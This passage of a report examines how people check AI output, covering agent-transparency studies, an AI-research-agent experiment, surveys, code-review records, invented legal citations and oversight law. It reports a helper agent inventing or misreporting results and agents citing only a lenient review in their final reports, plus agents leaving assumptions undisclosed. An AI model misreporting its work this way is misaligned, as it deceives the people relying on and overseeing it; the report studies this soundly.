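The ranking of the displays is tentative because the percentages for wrong answers match 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, and each display came with different questions. On some questions the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a right judgement. The participants' reasons are more informative. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart of the analyst's agent would also show her a reasonable process, in which the agent opens the file, cleans the data and calculates growth.

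A list of assumptions would serve her better, and participants liked this feature. But the researchers had written the lists themselves. A real agent would have to recognise that leaving out shops was a choice worth reporting, and if it had, it might not have left them out. A person or system other than the agent may need to look for such choices. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether monitoring systems can find important choices that an agent did not bring to the user's attention, such as assumptions it made when the instructions were incomplete, and point to evidence that the user can check.

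In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that combined the lists of requirements and assumptions with more context about the steps. People found errors faster than with the normal display, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, faster checking combined with more confidence in wrong results could do harm if people then check less.

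### An expert's check of a long product

The analyst could settle her question by counting rows. Other long pieces of work have no such test, and only someone who knows the subject can judge them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows what judging such work involves. The study used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike what it usually handles. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. It had to write its own paper, which one of the original researchers then reviewed.

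The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired computers that kept crashing. Both reviewers still rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewers objected mostly to the agents' choices rather than their calculations. One agent had tried a few ways to detect unusual data from a model's internal workings, found that they failed, and concluded that no method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found the experiments bizarre and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Both complained that the writing made it hard to tell what mattered, even after the research team had asked the agents for a more readable version.

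The reviewers could judge this because they had spent months on the same questions. They knew which data a serious test would need and how much of each paper earlier work had already covered. Kirgis and colleagues say that reviews this deep take days, which is why they studied only two papers. Most people who give an agent a task have much less time and often know less about the subject.

The reviewers found that the papers were weak, and the agents' logs showed why. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Everything it did later, including many extra experiments, built on that early choice. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in the logs where a helper agent had invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, caught all five, but the system's internal checks did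 not correct the poor choice of method.

These are only two cases. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions, but newer models may do better.

AI critics also reviewed the agents' work, and they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. One critic pointed out that a few failed attempts don't prove that nothing could work, which was Nguyen's main objection. But the critics listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents qualified their claims instead of starting again. Unlike the AI critics, the human reviewers judged which faults were fatal.

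In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its review in their final reports. Readers of those reports would have benefited from checking the other reviews too. But they still couldn't have been sure what the rejections meant, because both papers were bad, and you can't tell from that whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

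## Do people check when nobody makes them?

The reviewers of the agents' papers had agreed to read them closely, and in most experiments on checking, researchers ask people to judge an output, then count how many errors those people catch. Nobody asks an analyst with a report due that day to check the output she uses. Evidence about what people do in her position has to come from surveys, usage logs, company records and court cases.

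### What people say they do

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Of the employees who used AI, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it. The 66% includes people who did this once as well as people who never check, so it doesn't show what share of outputs goes unchecked. Some of them were probably right not to check, since checking can be more trouble than the errors it prevents.

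In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people, all of whom used such tools at least once a week, according to Campus Technology (2025). People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Much of their critical thinking went into verifying information and fitting the AI's answer into their work.

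These are correlations between things people reported about themselves. Someone may trust the AI on a task because it has always done that task well, in which case thinking less is sensible. The survey can't distinguish this from misplaced trust, because nobody checked whether the outputs were right.

### Traces in conversations

Usage records don't depend on memory. Anthropic (2026), in its AI Fluency Index, used software to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with its model Claude during one week in January 2026. About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave clearer instructions but questioned the result less:

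| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

One explanation is that work that looks finished seems to need less checking. But Anthropic also points out that people may test a program by running it or show a draft to a colleague, and neither would show up in the conversation. Accuracy may also matter less for some artifacts, such as the layout of a web page.

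Users who refined Claude's first response over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't. Longer conversations may not cause the checking, since a user who spots a mistake has a reason to continue. The sample also left out anyone who asked one question, copied the answer and closed the window, and these people may check least.

### A company that doubled its output

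Software companies keep unusually good records of checking, because programmers normally review each other's changes before merging them into the main program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

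The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The share that was merged fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of the total.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of pull requests also tripled, so the table converts these percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

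| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 99 |

By this rough calculation, people commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that went through without any person looking at them rose about ninefold.

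The stable merge and revert rates don't prove that the missing reviews didn't matter. The merge rate is poor evidence because a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high one. The revert rate is better, but it only counts faults that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. If a program miscalculates one customer's discount for a month and nobody complains, the fault appears in neither rate. He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say they can't rule out defects or code that will be harder to maintain.

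The skipped reviews might also have found very little. The automated reviewers may have caught the serious faults, and someone who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. The company could find out by asking experienced engineers to review a random sample of the unreviewed changes, much as METR did with patches that had passed their tests.

The main cause seems to have been the volume of changes rather than special trust in AI. The number of reviewers grew by only half. When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. The AI-written changes also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge.

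Records from other projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people in 224 organisations reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than those by people. Reviewers may look more closely at code openly written by an agent than at code a colleague wrote with AI help.

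### Invented cases in court

A made-up court case is one of the easiest errors to catch, yet some still reach the courts. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about filings that contained AI-invented material, mostly false citations. The list had reached 2,334 cases when Robert interviewed him in November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 US entries on the list in October 2026, of which 885 concerned such people and 587 concerned lawyers.

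The list counts only errors that someone caught and a court discussed. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, how many had their citations checked, or how many false citations went unnoticed, so the list can't be used to calculate a rate. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

His quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models. If he is right, people may be checking no more than before and just have fewer invented cases to miss. An analysis described by UA.News in *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* also supports his explanation, though it has not been peer reviewed.

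*Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that a team led from Columbia University compared 21.6 million references in 500,000 scientific papers with publication databases. Papers with suspect references rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in early 2026. Two experts reviewed a sample of 400 suspect references and confirmed 85.8% as fictitious. The audit can't show that AI produced them all, but each paper's authors and the journal's reviewers had the chance to look up the cited titles.

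### A firm that had the rules

Law firms with plenty of resources also make such errors. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) describes a case at a firm that advises OpenAI.

On 9 April 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The motion misquoted legal authorities and cited some that did not exist. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner noticed the errors and told the firm.

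On 18 April, Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the restructuring practice, wrote to the judge to apologise. In mandatory training on AI, the firm had told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its office manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently before sending anything to a court. Nobody had followed these rules for the motion. The firm's ordinary citation review should have caught the errors whether or not AI was involved, but it also failed.

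The letter came with a list of dozens of corrections across several documents. Some of the mistakes were probably human, according to a passage of the letter quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). The firm checked its other filings in the case and filed a corrected motion, and Dietderich phoned his opponents to thank them.

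The firm had training, a written rule and a second check, and the errors still reached the judge. One case can't show how often such safeguards work, since firms don't tell judges about errors they caught in time. The people who found these errors had a strong reason to look, because opposing lawyers gain from every mistake in a motion. A colleague checking the motion under deadline benefits mostly from finishing quickly.

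### Making people think first

If rules and training can fail, a designer might build the check into the interface. Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only if they asked.

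People over-relied on the AI less with these designs than when they simply saw its suggestion with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, and gave the worst ratings to those that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to drop the most effective ones. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't, though the second group may need the help more.

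Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's can also make them too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower.

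In open-ended work, the user often has no first answer to give. The prescribing doctor could instead write down what would change her decision, such as a drug reaction or poor kidney function, and then look for each item, though these experiments didn't test that. A tool for long answers could work more like VArify, which shows the evidence before the answer.

### Warnings and practice with failures

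A warning is easier to add than a new interface, and most chatbots already have one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of discouraging over-reliance, including a disclaimer, with 400 people. The tasks were logic questions from a law school admissions test and estimates of quantities in pictures. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

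Training seems to help more when people experience a failure during it. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. The mandatory modules at Sullivan & Cromwell stressed the risk of invented cases. A module that inserted a false citation into a lawyer's own draft, then showed her that she had missed it, would be closer to the training that led to more thorough checking.

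But the training people need depends on how they judge their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), people took a tutorial that showed them how well they were really doing on logic questions. It helped those who had overestimated themselves, who tended to ignore good advice from the AI, but it could make reliance on the AI worse for those who had underestimated themselves.

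These experiments were all too short to show whether people still stop to think after the five-hundredth prompt. Anthropic's paid testers became much less alert after only 50.

### What the rules require of lawyers

Professional rules generally let people choose how to check their work, but people can be punished if the result is bad. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court is responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote the draft. The American Bar Association says, in an opinion quoted by Vaquill, that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A firm's managers must also set clear policies.

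The penalties are usually modest. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. Suppose checking the 40 citations in a brief takes two hours, which the lawyer values at $600. If a $3,000 fine were her only concern, checking would be worthwhile only if skipping it carried at least a one in five chance of being fined. But the fine is rarely all she risks. Embarrassment in the legal press may harm her more, and some courts have imposed much harsher penalties.

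In February 2026, a New York federal judge entered a default judgment against a company because its lawyer kept filing false citations despite warnings and the threat of sanctions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). The company lost the case over work it probably had no way to check.

Judges can make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi judge's order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and quoted invented passages of a law. A clerk had drafted the order with AI. In October 2026, an appeals court sent the case to a different judge.

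### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead starts with the company that makes the system. Companies must design high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The article doesn't cover other systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

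These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 will still not protect an analyst who asks a general chatbot for a market report.

The article doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, and it rarely specifies what a check should consist of. It does for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a list of suspects. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

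### Blame without the means to check

Critics object that such rules assign blame without making checking any easier. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect. He thinks the policies also do harm, because a faulty system looks acceptable once a person is nominally in charge of it. Responsibility can also fall on whoever has the least power. The law firm Buchalter escaped sanctions for invented cases after an associate took the blame and the firm promised more training, as ABA Journal reports in *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame*.

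The objection is weak for invented citations because lawyers can check them quickly. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for this from the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation. A lawyer who skips the check has chosen to, and a duty would give her a reason to do it and her firm a reason to pay for the time.

The objection is much stronger for omissions. A rule that makes the prescribing doctor answerable for every summary she accepts doesn't help her find a reaction the summary omits. She would do better if the duty fell partly on the company that sold the tool, as it does under Article 14 and would under Doshi-Velez and Glassman's proposal to NIST.

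Green proposes requiring public agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A hospital could do something similar by removing a known drug reaction from a few test summaries each month and counting how many of the omissions its doctors notice. If they notice one in four, requiring them to sign off on summaries won't protect patients.
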